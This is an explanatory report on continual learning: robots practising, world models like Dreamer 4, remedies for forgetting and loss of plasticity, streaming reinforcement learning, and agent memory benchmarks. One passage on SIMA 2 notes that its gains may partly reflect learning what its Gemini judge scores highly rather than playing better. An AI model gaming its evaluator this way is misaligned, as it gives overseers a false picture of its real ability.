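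Updating faster didn't always help either. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave the 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 steps and 75.0% for every 100. With 120 trials per setting, the gap between 500 and 1,500 steps could be chance, but the gap between 500 and 100 is less likely to be. These results cover one job and one method, so they're weak evidence against Sutton's hope of learning at every moment, but they suggest that an agent sometimes needs to see how a policy performs before changing it.

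AgiBot's robots learned while they worked, in that their weights changed during the working day, but the work was unusual because an operator reset the scene after every attempt. Products are further behind: Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement from the same month, describes a service in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model and then run it on their robots, so the model learns in batches rather than during the work.

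### Gains from recordings alone

Robots have also improved a lot without practising. Generalist trains its models on large collections of recordings of people working with their hands. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese news report from August 2026, says that average success on several simple tasks rose from 64% to 99% once the collection had passed 500,000 hours. With a newer model, a person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot tries it with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's weights. Generalist describes this as reminding the model of something it could almost do already. That seems right, because a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grip.

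Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) likewise presents a single general model that performs as well as models fine-tuned for particular jobs. The model got a new kind of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. If general models keep improving like this, practice may matter mainly for speed and the last few per cent of reliability, though both are important in a factory.

### Diamonds from an imagined Minecraft

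Dreamer 4 is a more direct challenge to the idea that agents must learn by acting. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because they have to gather wood, make tools, use those to get better materials, and so on. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players and did not play the game until it was tested.

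Its training had three phases. First, a network learned to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions, which made it a world model. Next, Hafner and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the players on 20 smaller tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. It started from a moment in the recordings and chose an action, the world model generated the result, and the agent chose again. Reinforcement learning then improved its policy using the predicted rewards, while a penalty kept its behaviour close to what it had learned by imitation.

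In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven. That is a poor record by human standards, but no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a general model with much more pretraining, made one in 11%. Imagined practice also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation phase, and it helped most with the hardest steps. (Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out the order of the steps, because a fixed list of tasks guided it towards the diamonds.)

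This counts as practice for the policy, which chooses actions, gets consequences and changes, so its data are on-policy. The passive Atari agents failed largely because they never tested the actions they overrated, and Dreamer 4 can test such actions inside its world model. But these tests produce no new facts about Minecraft. If none of the players poured water on lava, the world model's prediction of the result is a guess, and the agent practises on that guess. Hafner and colleagues call the method offline for this reason, and it would not help the learner in Zanette's proof, whose dataset lacks the one measurement it needs.

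The world model is useful but still makes visible mistakes. A person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best rival model. But its context holds only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Perhaps the most important result is that only a small part of the data had to include the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues removed the mouse and keyboard actions from all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model still got at least 85% of the improvement in prediction that it got from having all the actions. So the model learned mostly from watching, and it needed a modest amount of action data to connect what it had learned to the controls. If this holds for household video and robot arms, a robot could learn much of how the world behaves from recordings and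 the rest from its own attempts.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer learned Minecraft by playing, with no human data. Every agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play, roughly half the 106 days of recordings that Dreamer 4 used. The comparison is loose because the earlier agent had simpler controls than a mouse and keyboard. Still, the result shows that recordings aren't necessary if an agent can fail for weeks without causing harm. A robot usually can't, which is why Hafner and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require that kind of practice.

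### What carries over, and who fixes the simulator

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) is an agent that plays 3D games from the picture on the screen. It is built on Gemini, the company's general model. Without further training, a small version of Gemini completed only 3.2% of tasks in such games, and a larger one 7.0%. Training with human play data and reinforcement learning brought SIMA 2 close to human level in the games it trained on. The researchers then tested whether it could teach itself to play ASKA, a survival game it had never seen.

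Gemini watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the researchers trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts in successive rounds. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. Because Gemini's scores were used for both training and testing, some of this gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly rather than from playing better. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, had a better test. A person told the trained agent what to do in the game, and it progressed much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

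SIMA 2 also practised inside Genie 3, a world model that generates lifelike scenes as the agent moves through them. After practising in urban scenes, it did better on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, so skills can carry over from one generated setting to another. However, these were mostly navigation tasks, in which small errors in the physics do little harm. Such errors matter much more when a robot drives a screw. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a slight error in the grip becomes a large one at the screw, and a simulator would have to model the contact to within a fraction of a millimetre.

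Roboticists disagree about how much robots can learn in simulation. Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot models will develop as language models did, with imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. He thinks people can't keep correcting robots by hand on every new task, and he expects the winning method to build conventional simulators from real-world data, train robots in them, and bring the results back to the real world. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of physical settings.

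Skills learned through real-world practice can also transfer poorly. When AgiBot's team trained on corrections from a single robot, success on the three harder jobs sometimes fell below what demonstrations alone had achieved. The team suspects the policy had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. A good simulator can at least vary such conditions easily.

Javed objects to simulators that people have to repair, so he told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves". The earlier Dreamer already did this within Minecraft. It learned its world model from its own play, so a wrong prediction led to data that could correct it. Dreamer 4 learns from recorded games instead, so its errors will remain until somebody records more games and retrains it.

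An agent could start with a world model like Dreamer 4's and correct it by acting, which would answer Javed's objection without weeks of uninformed trial and error. It would still need real attempts to find the model's errors, and those take time in the physical world.

### How many attempts fit in a day

A robot that makes one attempt a minute, day and night, makes 60 × 24 = 1,440 attempts a day. A thousand such robots make 1.44 million. Here is how long the practice in some well-known cases would take at that rate:

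| Practice | Attempts | One robot | A thousand robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, π∗0.6 | 600 | 10 hours | Under a minute |
| Assembling boxes, π∗0.6 | 1,920 | 32 hours | 2 minutes |
| Packing phones, 96-robot fleet | 9,834 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Learning to grasp, QT-Opt | 580,000 | 13 months | 10 hours |
| Proving theorems, AlphaProof | 100 million | 190 years | 69 days |

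*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, an early large experiment in which robots learned to pick up objects, used over 580,000 real grasps. AlphaProof, a program rather than a robot, could work through a hundred million proofs because each attempt happened inside a computer. A single robot doesn't have time for that many physical attempts, but the time required is at most a nuisance for a model with good pretraining that needs only hundreds or thousands.

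The figures in the last column are too optimistic for short jobs. If a thousand robots shared 600 attempts, 600 would make one attempt each and the rest none, so every attempt would use the same untrained policy. Learning happens in rounds because a robot has to try the improved policy before it can be improved again. However many robots there are, each round takes at least as long as one attempt plus the retraining.

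One attempt a minute is also faster than most of these jobs allow. The 96 robots packed phones from 10:37 to 18:30, and each averaged about one attempt every four minutes. Together they made 9,834 attempts, about 7% of what the same fleet would make in 24 hours at one a minute. Breakdowns took up only 1.3% of the robots' working time, although something failed about every 22 minutes. The need for human operators was a larger limit, because the whole fleet stopped for an hour at midday so that they could have lunch.

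Resetting the scene can take longer than the attempt. In the Ethernet experiment, resets and other overhead took 1 hour 45 minutes of the two hours. If a person needed 15 seconds to reset each scene, resetting for 1.44 million attempts a day would take 6,000 hours, or 750 people working eight-hour shifts. Robots in large fleets will need to reset their own scenes, and the fleets will need software that can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as Gemini did for SIMA 2.

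Robots also need more attempts to keep learning as they improve, because they fail less often. If a robot fails once in a thousand attempts and its software needs a hundred failures to learn from, it needs about 100,000 attempts. At one minute per attempt, that takes one robot 69 days and a thousand robots under two hours. A person who drops a plate once may be more careful for years, and these results give no evidence that robots can learn as much from a single mistake.

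## Can a neural network keep learning without losing what it knows?

A neural network that keeps training can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After long training, it can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Both problems lower test scores, so they are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may not help the other or may make it worse. Researchers have remedies for both that work on small and medium-sized networks in fairly short tests. It is much less clear that these would protect a leading language model through years of use.

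### Why new learning overwrites old

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many minutes a software build will take:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input x₁ is 1 for every build. The input x₂ is 1 if the project caches earlier results and 0 if it doesn't. The first project always uses a cache, and its builds take 2 minutes. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 1 and the model correctly predicts 2 minutes.

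The second project has no cache, and its builds take 3 minutes. The network predicts 1, which is 2 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, corrects each weight like this:

change in wᵢ = α × error × xᵢ

Here α is the step size, which sets how far the weights move. If α is 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, while w₂ doesn't change because x₂ is 0. After more steps w₁ settles at 3. The network now predicts the second project's build time correctly, but it predicts 4 minutes for the first project, whose builds still take 2.

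With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, meaning that a cache saves a minute, the network would get every build right, old and new. Training doesn't find those values because nothing in the new data pushes w₂ down.

Large models have the same problem, but across billions of weights, many of which serve several tasks at once. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls the problem a collision between new updates and old knowledge.

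Networks also forget because they compress what they learn into a limited number of weights, so they eventually have to drop something to make room, as *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out. No training method can prevent this kind of forgetting. The build-time network, however, lost something it could have kept, and most proposed remedies are for that kind of loss.

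### Why networks stop learning

Loss of plasticity usually takes longer to appear. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, measured it using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairing ImageNet's 1,000 categories gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went over 1,200 images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next task, except those in the final layer, which the researchers reset. The test covered only the newest task, so forgetting an earlier one could not lower the score directly.

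On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, a much simpler kind with no hidden layers, and at some step sizes they were worse.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. At first it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch at each stage, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

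Reinforcement learning can cause the problem even in a world that never changes, because the learner's data change whenever its behaviour does. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

The training method stayed the same throughout these experiments, so Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. Networks begin with small random weights, and the researchers found three ways in which trained networks had lost the advantages of that start:

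- Some units had died. A common type of unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. If z is negative for every example, the output and the gradient are both zero, and the unit's incoming weights stop changing. In a test with scrambled pictures of digits, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks.
- The weights had grown. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some changes and barely sensitive to others, so that no single step size works well.
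- Many units had become redundant. The researchers measured this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of a layer's activity that lies along its kth independent direction. If four units always produce the same output, their effective rank is 1.

These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. Prakash, He and colleagues offer a more mathematical explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They found that before a network fails on a new task, the error surface has lost most of its useful curvature, and gradient descent becomes ineffective.

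Larger networks seem to lose less plasticity. In the digit test, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less than those with 100, though they still lost some.

### Protecting old knowledge

The table compares the main remedies for forgetting, using the build-time network as an example. The first row gives the starting point, and the other rows give results after training on the second project.

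| Method | Weights | Build with a cache (really 2 minutes) | Build without a cache (really 3 minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the second project | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary training | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replaying old examples | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penalty on changing weights | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra weight for the new project | 1, 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 |

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Alternating between the two projects gives w₂ the correction it was missing, so it moves towards −1. Chen and colleagues consider replay the most direct remedy for forgetting. However, the developer has to store the old data and use computation to train on it again, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it. In the most thorough version, the developer discards the network and trains a new one on all the old and new data. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add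 a lot of new data, though it may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

Replay does not prevent loss of plasticity. The 18-layer network trained on all its old categories as well as the new ones and still fell behind.

A second approach makes important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, trains the network to minimise

error on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

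where wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. This needs no old data, only a few extra numbers per weight. But protection leaves less freedom to learn. The new project gives no information about w₂, so the network can improve only by changing w₁, which the old project also needs. With a penalty on w₁ as strong as the new error, the network compromises and gets both projects wrong by a minute. If it froze w₁ completely, it would learn nothing.

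Developers can also freeze the whole network and add a small module for each new task. In the table, the module is a single weight of 2 that the network uses only for the second project. This can almost eliminate forgetting, and training a module takes little compute. However, the modules take up more storage as tasks accumulate, and they slow the model slightly. Something also has to choose the right module for each job, which is easy if the developer labels the projects and harder if a user starts typing without saying which project it is. Because the modules are separate, lessons from the second project can't improve predictions for the first.

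### Layers that learn at different speeds

In an ordinary language model, the attention layers respond to each new token but keep nothing once the context is gone. The feed-forward layers store much of the model's long-term knowledge and stop changing when training ends. Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose adding components that update at speeds between these two.

One approach replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand, each applying all the corrections it has collected since its last update. Fast blocks adapt quickly but also lose information quickly. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still have it, and the fast block can recover it because the blocks' starting weights are trained together.

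The team converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models then learned to sort customer questions and encyclopedia entries into categories, with new categories arriving over time. They did better than both elastic weight consolidation and the same models without the new blocks.

In a more demanding test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context, then had to translate both into English. An ordinary model did much worse than when it learned each language separately. A version with three extra speeds did almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned them separately.

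Only the blocks due for an update change at any moment, which keeps the computation manageable. The design uses more memory than some rival methods, and Behrouz and colleagues left one such method out of their comparison partly because of this difference. A company that wanted each customer's assistant to learn separately would also have to store a set of changing blocks for each customer.

### Sutton's proposed cure

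Sutton's proposed solution has two parts. The first, he told Sequoia Capital, is to give every weight its own step size, replacing α with αᵢ in the formula for gradient descent. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them, while a few would change fast enough for the network to learn it.

Nobody could choose billions of step sizes by hand, so the network has to learn them too. One way is to raise a weight's step size when its corrections keep pointing in the same direction, and lower it when they cancel out. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method works without anyone marking where one task ends and another begins. It needs at least one extra number for every weight, and is part of why Javed would start with a new model.

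Step sizes alone would not let the build-time network learn the new project without losing what it knows. The new data give w₂ a correction of zero, which remains zero at any step size. The network needs another unit that responds differently to builds without a cache, so that it can learn the new project without changing w₁ much. Adding new units is the second part of Sutton's solution.

Continual backpropagation, the algorithm that Dohare and colleagues tested, supplies them by recycling units that contribute little. It trains the network as usual and adds four steps:

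1. Update a usefulness score u for each hidden unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|. Here h is the unit's output, and w_out stands for its outgoing weights.
2. Exempt units that are too new to have proved themselves. In the ImageNet test, this protection lasted for 100 updates.
3. Every so often, pick the remaining unit with the lowest score.
4. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it has no effect on the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

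Replacements are rare. The last layer of the 18-layer network had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, so about one unit was replaced every 200 steps.

This was the best of the methods that Dohare and colleagues tried on ImageNet, and it eliminated the 18-layer network's loss of plasticity. The walking robot also kept improving once the researchers added a slight penalty on large weights. That penalty takes little computation, and even without recycling it let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, though it only partly solved the problem in the digit test.

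Continual backpropagation needs little extra computation, but it could make forgetting worse. The usefulness score mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. Units used only for a company's annual tax return, for example, would look useless for most of the year, and the algorithm might recycle them before the next return is due. The image experiments were not designed to detect this, because the networks were either never retested on old tasks or kept training on all their old data. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm preserves the ability to learn, but they provide almost none that it prevents forgetting.

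### Learning from each moment once

Sutton's agents would have to use streaming methods. Javed says that updating a whole model on one example badly damages what it already knew, and that Cursor avoids this by updating on large batches. A single robot or personal assistant doesn't have many users to supply such batches.

Averaging over a batch of b independent examples reduces random error by a factor of √b, so a batch of 256 has a sixteenth of the noise of a single example. Consecutive moments are far from independent. A robot facing a wall sees much the same wall for the next minute, and updating after every glance pulls its weights towards values that work for walls. A random batch from a large store of past experience mixes walls with doors, people and open floor. A learner with such a store can also reuse each experience many times, while a streaming learner uses each only once.

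*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much popular algorithms depend on stored experience. It tested three of them with the store reduced to a single step, on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. Typical performance fell to roughly that of random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Older algorithms designed for streaming also failed when used to train deep networks.

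Their solution, Stream-X, makes three changes:

- It rescales observations and rewards using running averages, so that the size of the numbers doesn't vary wildly between tasks or over time.
- It keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale, and starts each unit with only a few connections, so that learning about one situation interferes less with others.
- It limits how far each weight can move in one step.

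If u is the proposed change to a weight, the third part works like this:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu/(v + ε)

Here v is a slowly fading record of the largest recent change, β (below 1) sets how slowly it fades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α. If u is usually around 1 and a freak event makes it 1,000, the weight moves by about α instead of 1,000α. The drawback is that the next ordinary changes are about a thousandth of their normal size until v has faded.

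The algorithms also keep a fading trace of recent gradients. When something surprising happens, they use the trace to adjust the weights behind earlier choices that may have led to it, without storing a record of those choices.

Stream-X often matched algorithms that learn from large stores of experience, using the same settings for every task. Running on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, it learned to play the video game Pong from the screen image. Its win rate against a scripted opponent rose from about 45% to 97%.

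Elsayed and colleagues also had a simulated ant walk on a floor that switched between grippy and slippery every 2 million steps. Each time a familiar floor returned, the streaming agent ended up walking at least as well as it had on the previous visit. A standard algorithm with a million stored steps did well on the first floor, but its performance collapsed after the first switch and did not recover. This is strong evidence that a streaming agent can keep adapting, but weaker evidence that it remembers, since Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the ant may have relearned each floor from scratch. They used only simple networks, so it isn't clear that the same changes would make a language model stable.

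### Training on the model's own attempts

The choice of training examples also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies correct answers from elsewhere, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from a pass or fail. A language model with 3 billion weights learned to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights learned to pick up a can.

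The researchers trained dozens of versions to compare models equally good at the new task. They then tested older abilities, such as general knowledge, programming and, for the robot, opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these almost unchanged, but copying caused substantial forgetting. When the new task was mathematics, copying produced even a small gain only with a sharp loss in older abilities.

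Their explanation is that most tasks have many correct answers, and copying can drag the model towards ones it would rarely have given. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 30%. If training simply removes the wrong answers, the model will use A about 86% of the time and B about 14%. If it copies examples that are all in style B, it will end up using B every time. Both models are always right, but the second has changed far more. The usual measure of this is the KL divergence between the new probabilities q and the old ones p:

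KL(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p)

It comes to about 0.5 bits for the first model and 3.3 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image test and 71% in the language models. Swapping p and q in the formula gave the best predictions. In the image test, the distance the weights had moved explained at most 58%, which is a reason to doubt that protecting individual weights is the best approach.

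Reinforcement learning turned out to offer no special protection against forgetting. In the image test, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to output, and training it to copy those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the chemistry task, a model trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from its mistakes.

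This is promising for agents that learn by acting, because their own attempts are on-policy data. But staying close to their existing behavior also limits what they can learn. A model that never succeeds at a task may still need examples from another source, despite the risk of forgetting.

Each of these experiments also taught only one new task. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues changed the task during training and found that reinforcement learning on the weights alone stalled. Their alternative puts task-specific details in the model's context, which the system improves using written feedback, while the weights change more slowly. The coding assistant, for example, would put the odd build script in its notes.

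With this division of labour, models needed as little as a third of the training samples and stayed closer to the original model, with up to 70% less KL divergence. They also forgot less and were better at learning the next task. So on-policy training reduces forgetting, but a model learning one task after another may still need to store the details outside its weights.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

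The largest model in any of these experiments is the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that Behrouz and colleagues converted. The largest K2 model has about 47 times as many weights, and the system Oak Lab hopes to build would have 125 times as many as the Llama model. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

That result also comes from a different remedy than Sutton's. Continual backpropagation has worked in plasticity experiments on much smaller networks, and Sutton hopes to combine it with learned step sizes in the next couple of years. "Totally curable" is therefore a prediction with little evidence for it.

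Larger networks lost less plasticity in the digit test, and Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models with more pretraining forgot less. If that pattern holds, a remedy that works in a model with 8 billion weights may work better in one with 375 billion.

The length of the tests is probably a bigger concern than the size of the models. Two languages are far fewer than the thousands of lessons an assistant might learn in a year. Dohare and colleagues found that severe loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a remedy can look complete in a short test and fail later.

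Sutton's own big world hypothesis also implies that an agent that keeps learning will eventually have to discard something, so "totally" can't be taken in its most literal sense. At best, the agent can keep what it will need again, but how recently it used something doesn't reliably predict whether it will be needed.

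## Can a model with fixed weights learn on the job?

A model with fixed weights can learn a good deal on the job if the surrounding software records what happened. Because its weights don't change, the model doesn't lose older abilities this way. In unfamiliar puzzle games, the best models of late 2026 work out the rules in fewer moves than a typical person. The gains are smaller in longer, messier work. In the most careful comparison so far, most of a small model's improvement came from its record of past attempts, and updating its weights as well added slightly more.

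### How a memory system works

In the simplest form of memory, the software saves everything the agent has done and puts it all in the model's context for the next task. This fails once the record outgrows the context, and it gets expensive to run well before then. A memory system keeps a shorter record and adds only the parts that look useful to the context.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a system called Spark, which their own company makes. They tested it on an agent that serves a bank's customers:

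1. During a conversation, the agent can search the store for lessons from earlier cases. It sees a lesson only if it decides to search.
2. When the conversation is over, the agent finds out whether it handled the case correctly.
3. It then writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", along with the question a future agent would probably ask. Later searches rely mainly on that question.
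4. Spark discards harmful or worthless rules, merges duplicates and prunes old ones. Agents also rate the rules they retrieve, which affects how high those rules rank next time.

The agent can't save anything in the middle of a conversation, because a confident mistake would then enter the store as a lesson.

Tablan and colleagues ran an agent on 97 banking tasks, four times each, both without memory and with a memory that started empty. Both versions could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. Without memory, Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With memory and a verdict of right or wrong after each case, it succeeded in 10.3%. The rate rose to 17.0% when it also received the correct list of actions after each failure. The same feedback raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

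The agent may have just been looking up answers it had already received. Tablan and colleagues reply that the rules describe situations in general terms, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that one model can use the other's rules. But another of their results suggests that lessons from one task didn't help much with others. Every task had its first run before any task had its second, so the later tasks in that first round could draw on lessons from most of the others. Even so, Mistral solved only nine tasks in that round, compared with six without memory, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. These differences are small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suspect the gains were small because each task depends on its own rule.

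So the store mostly helped the agent avoid repeating a mistake. That would be enough to get the coding assistant past its odd build script on Friday, but a manager would expect more from a trainee after a month.

The type of feedback also mattered a lot. Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections it solved 22 of those at least once, but with verdicts alone it solved only five. An agent told only that it was wrong can record what to avoid, but it still has to find the right approach itself.

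### Separating learning from ability

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score doesn't either, because the model may have been good at the job already. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts every task fresh. The difference between the two scores is its gain. (A similarly named test, CL-bench, measures something else: whether a model can apply knowledge from material supplied in its context, as *Continual Learning Exam* explains.)

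The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains: fixing bugs in one codebase, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival from medical studies, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Each domain has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working in it. The database, for example, contains Amazon product reviews under deliberately obscure names, with prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent answers 40 questions about it, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

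To compare different domains, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r_kept − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

Here r_kept is the average reward when the system keeps its experience, r_fresh is the average when it doesn't, and r_max is the highest possible average.

Suppose one agent needs 12 of its 15 queries when it starts fresh, for a reward of 0.2, and 6 when it keeps its experience, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, its normalised gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. A stronger agent needs 6 queries when it starts fresh and an average of 4.5 with experience, so its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7. It has a higher final reward than the first agent, but its normalised gain is only 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

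Asawa and colleagues compared several ways for an agent to remember. It could keep the whole record in context or maintain its own notepad. Mem0 extracts memories at every step and retrieves the ten that look most relevant. ACE edits a playbook after each task. Claude Code keeps one conversation and summarises it when it gets too long.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
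| Whole record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

They conclude that keeping the plain record works better than dedicated memory systems. The record did beat ACE and the notepad here, but Mem0 matched it on gain while earning a lower reward. The current leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has slightly different figures, with Mem0 ahead on gain by 22.4% to 18.9%. The margins of error are wide enough that either could be better.

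The set-up also favors the plain record. Each series has between 12 and 120 tasks, so much of the record can stay in context. A record of a year's work wouldn't fit, and the system would need some way to select what to keep. The result is a good reason not to use a complicated memory system for a short project, but it's weak evidence about long ones.

The notepad's one advantage was that it helped a model carry knowledge over to new conditions. Asawa and colleagues found that, on the first task after each change of conditions, Sonnet with a notepad had carried over the most useful knowledge. GPT-5.4 with the whole record had carried over almost none, so nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Writing notes may force a model to work out what is generally true, whereas a raw record makes it easy to copy whatever worked last time.

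Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the available gain, mostly from forecasting sales, monitoring signals and querying the database. It learned little from the codebase or the poker games. In the medical studies, spurious correlations seem to have misled every system, although experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable. Agents also often formed a belief early and kept it after feedback had shown it was wrong.

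These results are already dated. In late November 2026, the newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard were still Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and other tests suggest that models have since become much better at learning from context.

### Fewer moves than a person

The clearest improvement is in ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The games use no language and require almost no outside knowledge. The score is based on the square of the ratio between a person's number of actions and the model's, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

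When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Much of this came from better models, but changes in memory also made a large difference, even when the weights stayed the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record once it became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a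 sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed the same effect. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, in which a plan might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs to predict how guards would move and to search for a route. Such programs are also a form of memory, and they are easier to check than notes in English.

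ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people beat each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

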